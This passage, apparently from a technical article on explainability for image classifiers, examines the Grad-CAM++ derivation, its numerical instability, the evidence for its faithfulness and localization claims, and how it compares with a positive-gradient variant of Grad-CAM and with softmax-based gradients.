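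Grad-CAM fits the general form of a weighted sum of gradients, but it is not a special case of the derived Grad-CAM++ formula, which does not normally produce Grad-CAM's coefficients of $1/Z$. To produce them, $g^k_{ij} T_k$ would have to equal $Z - 2$, which is 194 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, at every position of every channel. Any other constant coefficient would give the same heatmap after normalization, but the formula does not usually produce a constant.

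The ReLU on the gradients can also change a channel's weight from negative to positive. Suppose a channel has gradients (1, −1, −1, −1). Grad-CAM gives it a weight of −0.5, so the channel lowers the heatmap's values. Grad-CAM++ discards the three negative gradients and gives the channel a positive weight. When activations are non-negative, every Grad-CAM++ weight is zero or positive, so the final ReLU has no effect.

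Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a ReLU to keep only positive gradients, because a positive gradient marks a place where a stronger activation would raise the class score. A version that also kept negative gradients performed worse in their tests. The ReLU does not follow from the derivation, since they drop it before differentiating and put it back afterwards.

A GAP network gives a useful check on the rule, because CAM's weights are known there. If the learned weight $w_k$ is positive and pooling takes the mean, every gradient in the channel is $w_k/Z$ and the activations total $Z F^k$, where $F^k$ is the pooled value. The Grad-CAM++ weight is then

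$$w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM++}} = \frac{w_k}{2 + w_k F^k}$$

The product $w_k F^k$ is the channel's contribution to the class score, so the rule reduces a channel's weight more when the channel contributes more. In the earlier two-channel example, the learned weights are 1 and 0.5 and both pooled values are 1.5. Grad-CAM++ gives weights of 0.286 and 0.182, a ratio of 1.57 to 1 instead of 2 to 1. The derivation starts from the CAM equation, but the resulting weights, unlike Grad-CAM's, differ from CAM's even in networks where that equation holds.

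### Errors in the derivation

Lerma and Lucas went through the derivation and found a problem at almost every step.

The CAM equation cannot determine the coefficients, because it is one equation per class with a separate unknown for every position of every channel. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 100,352 unknowns. Lerma and Lucas give the general solution, in which almost any set of numbers can serve as coefficients after they are all multiplied by the constant that makes the two sides equal.

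The CAM equation leaves the heatmap almost entirely undetermined, because normalization cancels any constant factor common to all the weights. In the footprint example, with a class score of 21, equal weights of 1 satisfy the equation because 15 + 4 + 2 = 21. Weights in Grad-CAM's ratio of 15 : 4 : 2 also satisfy it once they are rescaled to about 1.29, 0.34 and 0.17. Satisfying the equation is therefore no reason to prefer the equal weights that Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted.

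Grad-CAM++ reaches a single answer only by differentiating as though the coefficients were constants. But they depend on the activations, since the final formula contains $T_k$. Lerma and Lucas compare the mistake to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ for $\alpha$ by differentiating both sides. Treating $\alpha$ as a constant gives $\alpha = 2x$, but the correct answer is $\alpha = x$.

Even with constant coefficients, the differentiation leaves out terms. Changing one activation can change the gradient at other positions and in other channels, so the correct derivative includes mixed second derivatives, such as $\partial^2 Y / \partial A^k_{ij}\,\partial A^l_{ab}$, for every channel $l$ and every position $(a,b)$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep only the term in which both derivatives are with respect to the same activation. The missing terms are not negligible, because with $Y = \exp(S^c)$ and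 a piecewise linear logit, each mixed derivative is $e^{S^c}$ times the product of the logit's two gradients, the same form as the term they kept.

Restoring these terms does not rescue the derivation. Put $Y = \exp(S^c)$ into the equation that they differentiate, and $e^{S^c}$ cancels from both sides:

$$1 = \sum_k T_k \sum_{a,b} \alpha^k_{ab}\, g^k_{ab}$$

For a piecewise linear logit, the gradients stay fixed while the activations change slightly. If the coefficients are also constant, each inner sum is a fixed number. The channel totals $T_k$ can vary independently, so the right-hand side stays constant only if every inner sum is zero, which would make it 0 instead of the required 1. No constant coefficients can therefore satisfy the equation over even a small range of activations, so differentiating it as if they were constant is invalid.

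The derivation starts from the CAM equation, which makes $Y$ a weighted sum of channel totals, but this conflicts with the choice of $Y = \exp(S^c)$. In a GAP network, the logit $S^c$ is such a sum but its exponential is not, so the equation no longer describes the network. Using the logit itself would fit the equation, but the formula would then be 0/0.

Lerma and Lucas also show that the formula's coefficients can fail to solve the equation from which it was derived. Adding a linear function of the activations to $Y$ changes its value and first derivatives but not its second or third derivatives. The formula therefore gives the same coefficients for the original and modified $Y$, but these cannot in general solve the equation for both.

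Their last objection concerns the choice of exponential. If any smooth increasing function of the logit will do, so will $\exp(\lambda S^c)$ for any positive constant $\lambda$. Repeating the calculation gives

$$\alpha^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{2 + \lambda\, g^k_{ij}\, T_k}$$

Chattopadhyay and colleagues in effect set $\lambda = 1$, but the derivation gives no reason to prefer that value. The choice still matters after normalization because $\lambda$ changes the coefficients by different amounts, whereas a constant that multiplied every weight would cancel.

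Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The objections are correct, and together they leave the formula without a mathematical justification. They do not show that its heatmaps are bad, which experiments would have to test. Lerma and Lucas think that weighting each position separately might still be worthwhile with a justifiable formula.

### When the denominator approaches zero

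Lerma and Lucas also call the formula numerically unstable. The coefficient grows without limit as $g^k_{ij} T_k$ approaches −2, and they observed a few extreme values in VGG-16.

These extremes should have little effect on that network's heatmaps. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so $T_k$ is never negative, and the denominator can fall below 2 only where the gradient is negative. The ReLU on the gradients removes those positions from the sum. Where the gradient is positive, the coefficient always lies between 0 and 1/2. A denominator of exactly zero can still cause a problem, because it can produce an undefined value that a later multiplication by zero does not remove.

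Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention to exchange information between them, do not have this protection. Their features can be negative, so $T_k$ can be negative and the denominator can approach zero where the gradient is positive.

Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ is unstable on some vision transformers. They measured how much a heatmap changes when the image changes slightly, so higher scores mean less stable maps. On ViT-B/16, in which every patch attends to every other, Grad-CAM++ scored 17.18 and Grad-CAM scored 1.94. On Swin-B, which limits attention to local windows, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.206 and Grad-CAM scored 0.204. A few failures seem to dominate the Grad-CAM++ average on ViT-B/16. In a second run on 100 images, its median score was about 2, its mean was 18.1, and its worst was 523. On MaxViT-S, another transformer, Grad-CAM++ produced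 a map with the same value at every position for 78 of the 100 images.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the second and third derivatives. They argue that when all the patches interact, the third-derivative term can cancel the second-derivative term and bring the denominator close to zero. This reasoning applies to the general formula. Lerma and Lucas found that most implementations use powers of the first gradient instead. If the software Nishankar and colleagues used did the same, it never computed those derivatives, and negative channel totals are a more likely cause. Either cause would produce occasional extreme weights, so the stability scores cannot show which one was responsible.

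### The footprint example with the final formula

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used hand-picked coefficients to make the three channels equal. The formula they derived gives a different result. In the example, a channel with $n$ active positions has a total of $n$. If the gradient at those positions is $g$, its weight is

$$w = \frac{n g}{2 + n g}$$

With $g = 1$, the three weights are 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The largest is 1.76 times the smallest, compared with 7.5 times for Grad-CAM. The formula removes much of the difference but not all of it, and how much it removes depends on the size of the gradient:

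| Gradient at active positions | Weights for 15, 4 and 2 positions | Ratio to the smallest weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0698, 0.0196, 0.0099 | 7.05 : 1.98 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.429, 0.167, 0.091 | 4.71 : 1.83 : 1 |
| 1 | 0.882, 0.667, 0.500 | 1.76 : 1.33 : 1 |
| 10 | 0.987, 0.952, 0.909 | 1.09 : 1.05 : 1 |
| Grad-CAM, any of these gradients | proportional to 15, 4 and 2 | 7.5 : 2 : 1 |

When $ng$ is much smaller than 2, all three denominators are close to 2, so the weights are nearly proportional to the sums of the gradients, as in Grad-CAM. When $ng$ is much larger than 2, the denominators are close to $ng$, so every weight approaches 1.

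These ratios depend only on the product $\lambda g$, so scaling the arbitrary constant $\lambda$ has the same effect as scaling the gradient. Gradients of 0.01 with $\lambda = 100$ give the ratios in the third row. $\lambda$ therefore sets how strongly the rule corrects for footprints, but the derivation does not determine its value. For the same reason, multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant changes the Grad-CAM++ heatmap, although the classes stay in the same order and the Grad-CAM heatmap stays the same.

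In a GAP network, the correction creates a new imbalance. The three channels have pooled values of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. If all three have a learned weight of 1, Grad-CAM weights them equally, but Grad-CAM++ weights them in the ratio 0.93 : 0.99 : 1. With a learned weight of 20, the Grad-CAM++ ratio becomes 0.43 : 0.83 : 1, so the channel with the largest footprint gets less than half the weight of the one with the smallest.

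How much this matters in practice depends on the typical size of $g^k_{ij} T_k$ in trained networks. Lerma and Lucas found that it is small compared with 2 in VGG-16, which puts that network near the top row of the table, where Grad-CAM++ barely corrects for footprints.

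## Grad-CAM++: the evidence on faithfulness and multiple objects

Since the derivation does not justify the Grad-CAM++ formula, the evidence for it is experimental. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared it with Grad-CAM on VGG-16. They measured how confident the network stays when given only the highlighted parts of an image, how well the heatmap overlaps the object, and which heatmap people prefer. Grad-CAM++ did better on nearly every measure. None of these tests isolates their main claim, that Grad-CAM++ finds several objects of the same class where Grad-CAM tends to miss some.

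### Average drop, increase in confidence and win rate

A heatmap is faithful if it highlights what the network actually used. To test this, Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each image by its heatmap, pixel by pixel. Pixels where the heatmap is 1 keep their brightness, and pixels where it is 0 turn black. The network then classifies the darkened image. If $p_i$ is its confidence in the class for the full image $i$ and $q_i$ is its confidence for the darkened one, the average drop over $N$ images is

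$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;p_i - q_i)}{p_i}$$

For example, suppose the network's confidence that an image shows a tiger is 0.8. Multiplying the image by the Grad-CAM heatmap lowers the confidence to 0.4, a drop of (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8, or 50%. If multiplying it by the Grad-CAM++ heatmap instead gives a confidence of 0.6, the drop is 25%, so Grad-CAM++ wins on this image. A method's win rate is the percentage of images on which it has the smaller drop.

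Confidence can also rise, because darkening may hide something that had lowered it. If it rose from 0.8 to 0.9, the drop would count as zero. The increase in confidence is the percentage of images on which confidence rises. It ignores the size of the rise, so a gain of 0.01 counts as much as a gain of 0.2.

| Images | Measure (%) | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Average drop (lower is better) | 46.56 | 36.84 |
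| ImageNet | Increase in confidence | 13.42 | 17.05 |
| ImageNet | Win rate | 29.28 | 70.72 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Average drop (lower is better) | 28.54 | 19.53 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Increase in confidence | 21.43 | 18.96 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Win rate | 39.44 | 61.47 |

Grad-CAM++ scores better than Grad-CAM on all three measures on ImageNet, but Grad-CAM scores better on increase in confidence on VOC 2007. The two VOC win rates add up to 100.91%, which is impossible if every image has one winner. Either a misprint or counting ties as wins for both methods would explain this, and neither would change which method is ahead.

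On the VOC images where confidence did not rise, the average drop works out at about 36% for Grad-CAM and 24% for Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM's heatmaps raised the network's confidence on more images, but lowered it more on the rest. A narrow heatmap could have both effects, because it hides more of the surroundings, including objects of other classes, but is also more likely to hide part of the object itself.

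Grad-CAM++ heatmaps are less narrow than Grad-CAM's. In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) measured the total brightness of each heatmap on a scale where 100 means fully bright everywhere. For VGG-16, Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 15.65 and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps averaged 26.33. A brighter heatmap leaves more of the image visible, which by itself should reduce the drop in the model's confidence.

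Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated this objection, compared the network's confidence with the area of the image it was shown, and concluded that larger heatmaps did not explain their result. A later experiment suggests that heatmap size matters more than they thought. In *Score-CAM* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on 2,000 ImageNet images with VGG-16, but blacked out half of the pixels for every method. The average drop was 47.8% for Grad-CAM and 45.5% for Grad-CAM++, a gap of 2.3 points instead of nearly 10. Confidence rose slightly more often with Grad-CAM, on 19.6% of images compared with 18.9% for Grad-CAM++.

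Other repetitions with VGG-16 disagree about which method is better. Poppi and colleagues used the entire ImageNet validation set and found a much larger advantage for Grad-CAM++, with average drops of 66.42% for Grad-CAM and 32.88% for Grad-CAM++. But *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021), which proposes a rival method, reports the opposite order on the VOC 2007 test images, with drops of 49.47% for Grad-CAM and 60.63% for Grad-CAM++. Average drop is sensitive to the test setup, and a heatmap that highlights almost everything can get a nearly perfect score. The original figures are good evidence that Grad-CAM++ heatmaps preserved more of the network's confidence in that setup, but weaker evidence that they better identify what the network used.

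### Localization and human preference

For the localization test, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used VOC 2012 images, which come with boxes around the objects. They kept the part of each normalized heatmap above a threshold and scored its overlap with the box, again dividing the shared area by the total area the two cover together.

| Threshold | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
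| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

With no threshold, the two methods are practically equal, because every position with a value above zero counts in full, however faint it is. Raising the threshold removes the faint positions. A heatmap with one bright peak then loses most of the object along with the background, while a more evenly bright heatmap keeps the object and loses mainly the background.

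A small example reproduces the pattern. Suppose an object fills four positions, and two positions of background beside it are also faintly lit:

| Heatmap | Values on the object | Values on the background | Overlap at 0 | Overlap at 0.25 | Overlap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bright peak | 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| More even | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

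Both heatmaps highlight the same positions and rank every object position above the background. They differ only in how quickly the values fall from the peak. The VOC scores follow the same pattern. As the threshold rises, Grad-CAM's scores fall immediately, while Grad-CAM++'s scores first improve and then fall.

The size of Grad-CAM++'s advantage therefore depends on the threshold. It is 0.10 at a threshold of 0.25 and 0.12 at 0.5, but a user who wants a box would choose the threshold that suits the method. The best scores among the three thresholds are 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM, a difference of 0.05. Grad-CAM's best possible score may be higher, since Selvaraju and colleagues drew their boxes at 0.15, between two of the thresholds in this test. More even brightness still helps someone looking at the heatmap without a threshold, because faint parts of an object are easy to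 overlook.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also asked 13 people to compare the two methods' heatmaps for 250 ImageNet images. Each image was worth one point, divided according to the answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, so about two-thirds of the answers that expressed a preference favoured Grad-CAM++. The remaining 84.23 points, a third of the total, went to "same", so for many images the difference was hard to see or did not matter to the viewers.

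These people could judge whether a heatmap covered the object, but not whether the network had relied on the parts it covered. If a network recognizes a dog from its face alone, a faithful heatmap would highlight only the face, and viewers might well prefer one that covered the whole dog. The preference is therefore useful evidence for choosing a heatmap to show to people, but it does not test faithfulness.

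### Several objects of one class

The claim about multiple objects has spread widely. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review, lists better identification of multiple occurrences as a property of Grad-CAM++, for example. The original paper directly supports the claim with only a few example figures, in which Grad-CAM++ highlights more of the objects than Grad-CAM does. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not divide images by the number of objects in their main tests, their further analyses or the appendices, where they repeat tests on AlexNet and ResNet-50.

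The ImageNet averages cannot fill this gap, because most of the images contain only one object of the class. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) counts the annotated boxes in the 50,000 validation images. Of these, 38,285 have one box, 9,337 have two to four, and 2,378 have five or more, so 23% contain several objects. If Grad-CAM++ had no advantage on the single-object images, its average drop on the rest would have to be about 41 points lower than Grad-CAM's to produce the overall difference of 9.72 points. That is hard to believe when Grad-CAM's average drop over the whole set is only 46.56%. Much of the measured advantage probably comes from images with a single object.

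In an image with several objects, some of them can be enough to preserve the network's confidence. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a network's output. In scenes such as a basket of strawberries or a row of monitors, its masks cover only one or a few of the objects, because these give the network enough evidence. A heatmap that highlights one strawberry could therefore have almost no drop in confidence and score as well as one that highlights every strawberry.

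The tests in *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* show the same redundancy. One test removes pixels in order of importance and averages the network's confidence as they are removed. For VGG-16 and heatmaps from RISE, which scores regions by hiding random parts of the image, this average rises from 0.0845 with one object to 0.1246 with five or more, because the remaining objects keep the confidence up. The study groups its results by number of objects, as a test of the Grad-CAM++ claim would need to, but it compares RISE only with a modified version of itself.

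Later papers mostly add example figures, and these conflict. Wang and colleagues show an image in which Grad-CAM picks out one object and Grad-CAM++ picks out all of them. They also ran a localization test, but for convenience they used only images with a single box for the class. *Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization* (2019) shows images of boats, birds and bicycles in which Grad-CAM++ finds only some of the objects. Both papers use their examples to promote a new method, so the examples are probably not typical.

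Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, came close to a proper test. They joined four photographs into a 2 × 2 mosaic, two from the target class and two from other classes, and included Grad-CAM++ among the methods they examined. Their score is the share of the heatmap's total that falls on the two target photographs together, so a heatmap confined to one target photograph gets the same perfect score as one that covers both. Comparing the totals for the two target photographs in the same mosaics would show whether a method had missed one.

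No published experiment appears to have compared Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ separately on images with one object and images with several. Grad-CAM++ may still be better at showing several objects. Its more even brightness would make a second or third object easier to see, and without negative weights no channel can darken an object that another channel has highlighted. But these properties would also keep objects of other classes visible, and Fu and colleagues found that Grad-CAM++ separates classes poorly. A good test would therefore count both the objects of the target class that a heatmap highlights and the objects of other classes that it highlights by mistake.

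If Grad-CAM++ does find more objects, the footprint correction may not be the reason, since it has little effect in VGG-16. The method's other change is to discard negative gradients, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues did test.

### Allowing negative gradients

Their ablation removes the ReLU from the gradients in Grad-CAM++, so that negative gradients enter the sum as well. They ran this version on the 2,510 images of the VOC 2007 validation set and compared it with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's average drop and increase in confidence are identical to those in the main VOC test, so the results for the full method can stand beside them:

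| Version | Average drop (%) | Increase in confidence (%) | Win rate against Grad-CAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 28.54 | 21.43 | |
| Grad-CAM++ with negative gradients allowed | 32.43 | 19.12 | 26.09 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.53 | 18.96 | 61.47 |

With negative gradients allowed, Grad-CAM++ does worse than Grad-CAM on all three measures, and Grad-CAM wins on 73.91% of the images. The pixel coefficients, which the derivation was meant to justify, therefore raise the average drop by 3.89 points on their own. Adding the ReLU then lowers it by 12.90 points. The increase in confidence is slightly higher without the ReLU.

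Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the result as support for using only positive gradients. It shows that their method needs the ReLU, but not that negative gradients are useless in general, because the method's coefficients differ for positive and negative gradients of the same size. Suppose a channel's activations total 2 and it has gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 at two positions. The coefficient $1/(2 + g^k_{ij} T_k)$ is 1/3 for the positive gradient and 1 for the negative one, so the channel's weight is 0.167 − 0.5 = −0.333. Grad-CAM would give it a weight of zero. Removing the ReLU also exposes the heatmap to the instability that Lerma and Lucas described, which may explain some of the worse results.

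The ablation also omits a test of the ReLU alone, which would be Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero before averaging. It tests only the coefficients, with and without the ReLU. If the ReLU alone performed as well as Grad-CAM++, the coefficients would be unnecessary. Lerma and Lucas later ran this comparison.

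## Grad-CAM with positive gradients: a simpler rule close to Grad-CAM++

Lerma and Lucas suspected that Grad-CAM++ owes its results to one step, discarding negative gradients, and that its pixel coefficients hardly matter. The ablation in the Grad-CAM++ paper had shown that the method does badly without this step. To find out whether the step is enough by itself, Lerma and Lucas set negative gradients to zero in Grad-CAM and changed nothing else. They call the result Grad-CAM+:

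$$w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM+}} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij})$$

A channel with gradients (3, −1, −1, −1) has a weight of 0 under Grad-CAM and 0.75 under Grad-CAM+. As in Grad-CAM++, no channel can lower the heatmap's values.

Lerma and Lucas justify ignoring negative gradients by the intuition that they belong to places where another class is present, such as a region showing a cat when the user asks about "dog". This argument is weak. If a channel responds to cats and lowers the score for "dog", subtracting it from the "dog" heatmap should separate the two animals better than leaving it out, so Grad-CAM+ has to be justified by its performance.

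### Software that already computes it

Lerma and Lucas found the rule in existing software, under the name "Grad-CAM". One example is PyImageSearch's 2020 tutorial, which follows the tf-explain library. Its code averages only the positive gradients at positions where the activation is also positive, and it takes the gradients from the softmax output instead of the logit.

In networks with global average pooling (GAP), every gradient in a channel is the same, so the extra condition on the activations makes the average depend on how many positions are active. Three channels with equal, positive learned weights and 15, 4 and 2 active positions would get weights in the ratio 15 : 4 : 2. Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected to this imbalance, which true Grad-CAM does not have in a GAP network.

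A published comparison of "Grad-CAM" with Grad-CAM++ may therefore have used Grad-CAM+ instead of Grad-CAM, depending on the software. If Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ are nearly the same, such a comparison would find little difference.

### Why the pixel coefficients are nearly constant

The Grad-CAM++ weight divides each positive gradient by $2 + g^k_{ij} T_k$, where $T_k$ is the total of the channel's activations. If $g^k_{ij} T_k$ is small compared with 2, every coefficient is close to 1/2 and

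$$w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM++}} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}(g^k_{ij}) = \frac{Z}{2}\, w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM+}}$$

The factor $Z/2$ is the same for all channels and cancels in normalization, so the two heatmaps are nearly identical.

Lerma and Lucas measured these quantities in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. For one image, most values of $g^k_{ij} T_k$ lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the coefficients ranged from about 0.48 to 0.53. Only the coefficients up to 0.5 matter, since the rest belong to negative gradients, and these vary by just 4%. The coefficients also clustered around 1/2 over 10,000 images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set with the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet.

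A few coefficients were very large, with extremes of −83.78 and 42.94 for the single image and −1,398,101.4 and 559,240.56 for the whole set. The whole-set extremes have magnitudes of almost exactly $2^{23}/6$ and $2^{23}/15$, and $2^{-23}$ is the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 2. Their denominators were therefore only a few rounding steps from zero, so rounding largely determined the size of these coefficients.

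Lerma and Lucas rightly say that nothing justifies giving a position such huge importance, although in VGG-16 the ReLU on the gradients keeps these coefficients out of the weights.

Very small coefficients are more likely to affect a VGG-16 heatmap. They occur where a positive gradient is large and the channel is strongly active, and these positions add most to the channel's weight. The boxplots showing coefficients clustered around 1/2 omit outliers, so they may hide these cases. Suppose a channel's activations total 10, nine positions have a gradient of 0.01 and one has a gradient of 0.5. Nine coefficients are 0.476 and the tenth is 0.143, which gives a weight of 0.114, compared with 0.295 if all ten were 1/2. Relative to a channel with only small gradients, this channel gets less than 40% of the weight that Grad-CAM+ would give it, even though nearly all its coefficients are close to 1/2.

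### The comparison on ImageNetV2

Whether such cases matter is a question for experiment. Lerma and Lucas multiplied each image by its heatmap, as in the average drop test, and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class. For each image they divided the confidence under one method by the confidence under the other, then took the geometric mean of these ratios over all the images:

$$\text{relative performance} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{q'_i}{q_i}\Big)^{1/N}$$

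Here $q_i$ and $q'_i$ are the confidences for image $i$ with the first and second method's heatmaps. A value above 1 favours the second method. The geometric mean treats gains and losses evenly. If the second method doubles the confidence on one image and halves it on another, the geometric mean of the ratios 2 and 0.5 is 1. Their ordinary average is 1.25, which would wrongly favour the second method.

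Unlike average drop, the measure counts increases in confidence above the level for the full image. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so images on which both methods almost fail can strongly affect the result.

The test used the 4,219 of the 10,000 images for which VGG-16 gave the correct class a probability above 0.5. This keeps the network's mistakes from affecting the comparison, but it leaves out more than half of the images. Lerma and Lucas ran the test twice, once with gradients of the logit and once with gradients of the softmax probability.

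| Comparison | Relative performance, logit gradients | Relative performance, softmax gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM | 1.24 | 1.27 |
| Grad-CAM+ against Grad-CAM | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Grad-CAM++ against Grad-CAM+ | 1.06 | 1.01 |

Setting negative gradients to zero accounts for most of Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM. On a logarithmic scale, where successive ratios add up, Grad-CAM+ achieves about 70% of that improvement with logit gradients and about 93% with softmax gradients.

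An average ratio near 1 doesn't rule out large differences in both directions on individual images. The logarithm of the ratio of Grad-CAM++ confidence to Grad-CAM+ confidence had a standard deviation of 0.41 with logit gradients and 0.11 with softmax gradients. If the logarithms are roughly normally distributed, the ratio for two-thirds of the images was between 0.70 and 1.60 with logit gradients and between 0.90 and 1.13 with softmax gradients.

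Lerma and Lucas describe the two methods as "practically equivalent". That fits the softmax results well but is too strong for the logit results, where the methods often gave noticeably different confidences and Grad-CAM++ kept an average advantage of 6%. With 4,219 images, that advantage is too large to be chance. The coefficients therefore have an effect in VGG-16, but a smaller one than the ReLU's.

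Descriptions of Grad-CAM++ still mostly attribute its improvements to higher-order derivatives. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* says that these terms improve localization, and *MalariAI* says that the second- and third-order terms give more accurate weights to individual positions. The 2025 survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* warns that higher-order gradients may cause numerical instability in deep networks, although most software does not compute these gradients.

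### Gradients before and after the softmax

Why should the two rules agree better after the softmax? Write $P^c$ for the probability of class $c$. The chain rule gives its gradient as

$$\frac{\partial P^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = P^c \sum_{d\neq c} P^d\Big(\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} - \frac{\partial S^d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big)$$

The formula compares the chosen class's gradient with that of every other class $d$, weighting each comparison by $P^c P^d$. These weights add up to $P^c(1 - P^c)$, which is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the network becomes more confident. The sum is 0.09 when $P^c$ is 0.9 and about 0.01 when $P^c$ is 0.99.

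Smaller gradients bring the coefficients closer to 1/2. For example, suppose $g^k_{ij} T_k$ is 1 for the logit, so the coefficient is 1/3, and the gradients for the other classes are zero. The softmax gradient then gives a coefficient of 0.478 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.498 at 0.99. The paper does not specify whether the softmax version computes its coefficients from these smaller gradients. If it does, the close agreement is mainly due to the scale of the gradients and is weaker evidence that the coefficients are unimportant in general.

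The softmax also affects which gradients are positive. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and increasing the activation for a fur pattern raises the "cat" logit at a rate of 0.3 and the "dog" logit at a rate of 0.5. The gradient of the "cat" logit is positive, but the gradient of the "cat" probability is 0.6 × 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.048. Grad-CAM+ and Grad-CAM++ therefore keep the gradient if they use the logit and discard it if they use the probability.

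For plain Grad-CAM, averaging preserves the formula above. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves that Grad-CAM's softmax heatmap, before the final ReLU, is a weighted sum of differences between the chosen class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. This helps separate classes. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, ResNet-18's logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but its softmax heatmap did not. The proof does not extend to Grad-CAM+ or Grad-CAM++, because they apply a ReLU to the gradients before adding them up.

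Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, give another argument for using post-softmax scores. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes the gradients of the logits if that quantity depends on the activations. Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every image and still have quite different heatmaps when these are computed from the logits.

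*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a network to add the same term to every logit. The term depends strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The change leaves the probabilities and softmax heatmaps the same but badly distorts the logit heatmaps for a picture of a soccer ball. The demonstration does not show how often ordinary training produces large shared terms of this kind.

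The main disadvantage of the softmax is that its gradients vanish when the network is very confident. In exact arithmetic, normalization would restore a faint heatmap to full brightness, but software rounds its numbers. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* shows an axolotl image to which ResNet-18 gave a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$. A 32-bit number that close to 1 rounds to exactly 1. The logit heatmap highlighted the animal, but the softmax heatmap did not.

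Recommendations differ accordingly. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer softmax gradients but make an exception for Grad-CAM and related methods, because vanishing gradients affect these methods most. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that CAM-based methods tend to do better with probabilities. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proposes a compromise, which is to differentiate $S^c + \ln P^c$, the logit plus the log probability. The logit keeps the gradient from vanishing, and the log probability subtracts the other classes' gradients.

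On its own, using the logarithm of the probability should change Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM+ heatmaps only through rounding. It removes the factor $P^c$ from the gradient, and normalization would cancel that factor anyway. In a VGG-19 example, Lerma and Lucas could barely see a difference between the two versions of either method's heatmap. For Grad-CAM++, the factor does not cancel because the coefficients depend on the size of the gradients.

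### When the rules should differ

The approximation fails when $g^k_{ij} T_k$ is not small, which can happen just because a network's logits are on a larger scale. Multiplying the logits by 20 lowers a Grad-CAM++ coefficient from 0.476 to 0.25 but leaves the Grad-CAM+ heatmap unchanged.

When the product is much larger than 2 at every position with a positive gradient, each such position adds about $1/T_k$ to the weight, however large its gradient is. If $n_k$ is the number of these positions, then

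$$w_k^{\text{Grad-CAM++}} \approx \frac{n_k}{T_k}$$

At this extreme, Grad-CAM++ counts positive gradients and ignores their size, while Grad-CAM+ adds them up.

Outputs that combine many scores could move a network in this direction. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) describes Grad-CAM++ for a network that classifies every voxel (3D pixel) of a brain scan. The method differentiates the sum of all the voxel logits above a threshold. If an activation affects hundreds of those logits in the same direction, its gradient could be hundreds of times larger than for one voxel. The coefficients could then be far from 1/2 if the software computes them from powers of the gradient, as most software does. Nobody appears to have measured the coefficients in such a network.

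Negative activations can make Grad-CAM++ unstable on vision transformers. They also occur in ordinary convolutional networks if the user chooses the last convolutional layer itself as the target. In a ResNet, that layer's outputs can be negative because they have not yet passed through the normalization step and ReLU that follow it.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* reports that on ResNet-50, moving from the layer just before pooling back to the convolutional layer raised the average drop from 14.27% to 21.52% for Grad-CAM++, but only from 13.84% to 16.91% for Grad-CAM. Unstable coefficients may have contributed, but the move also makes gradients vary within each channel, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

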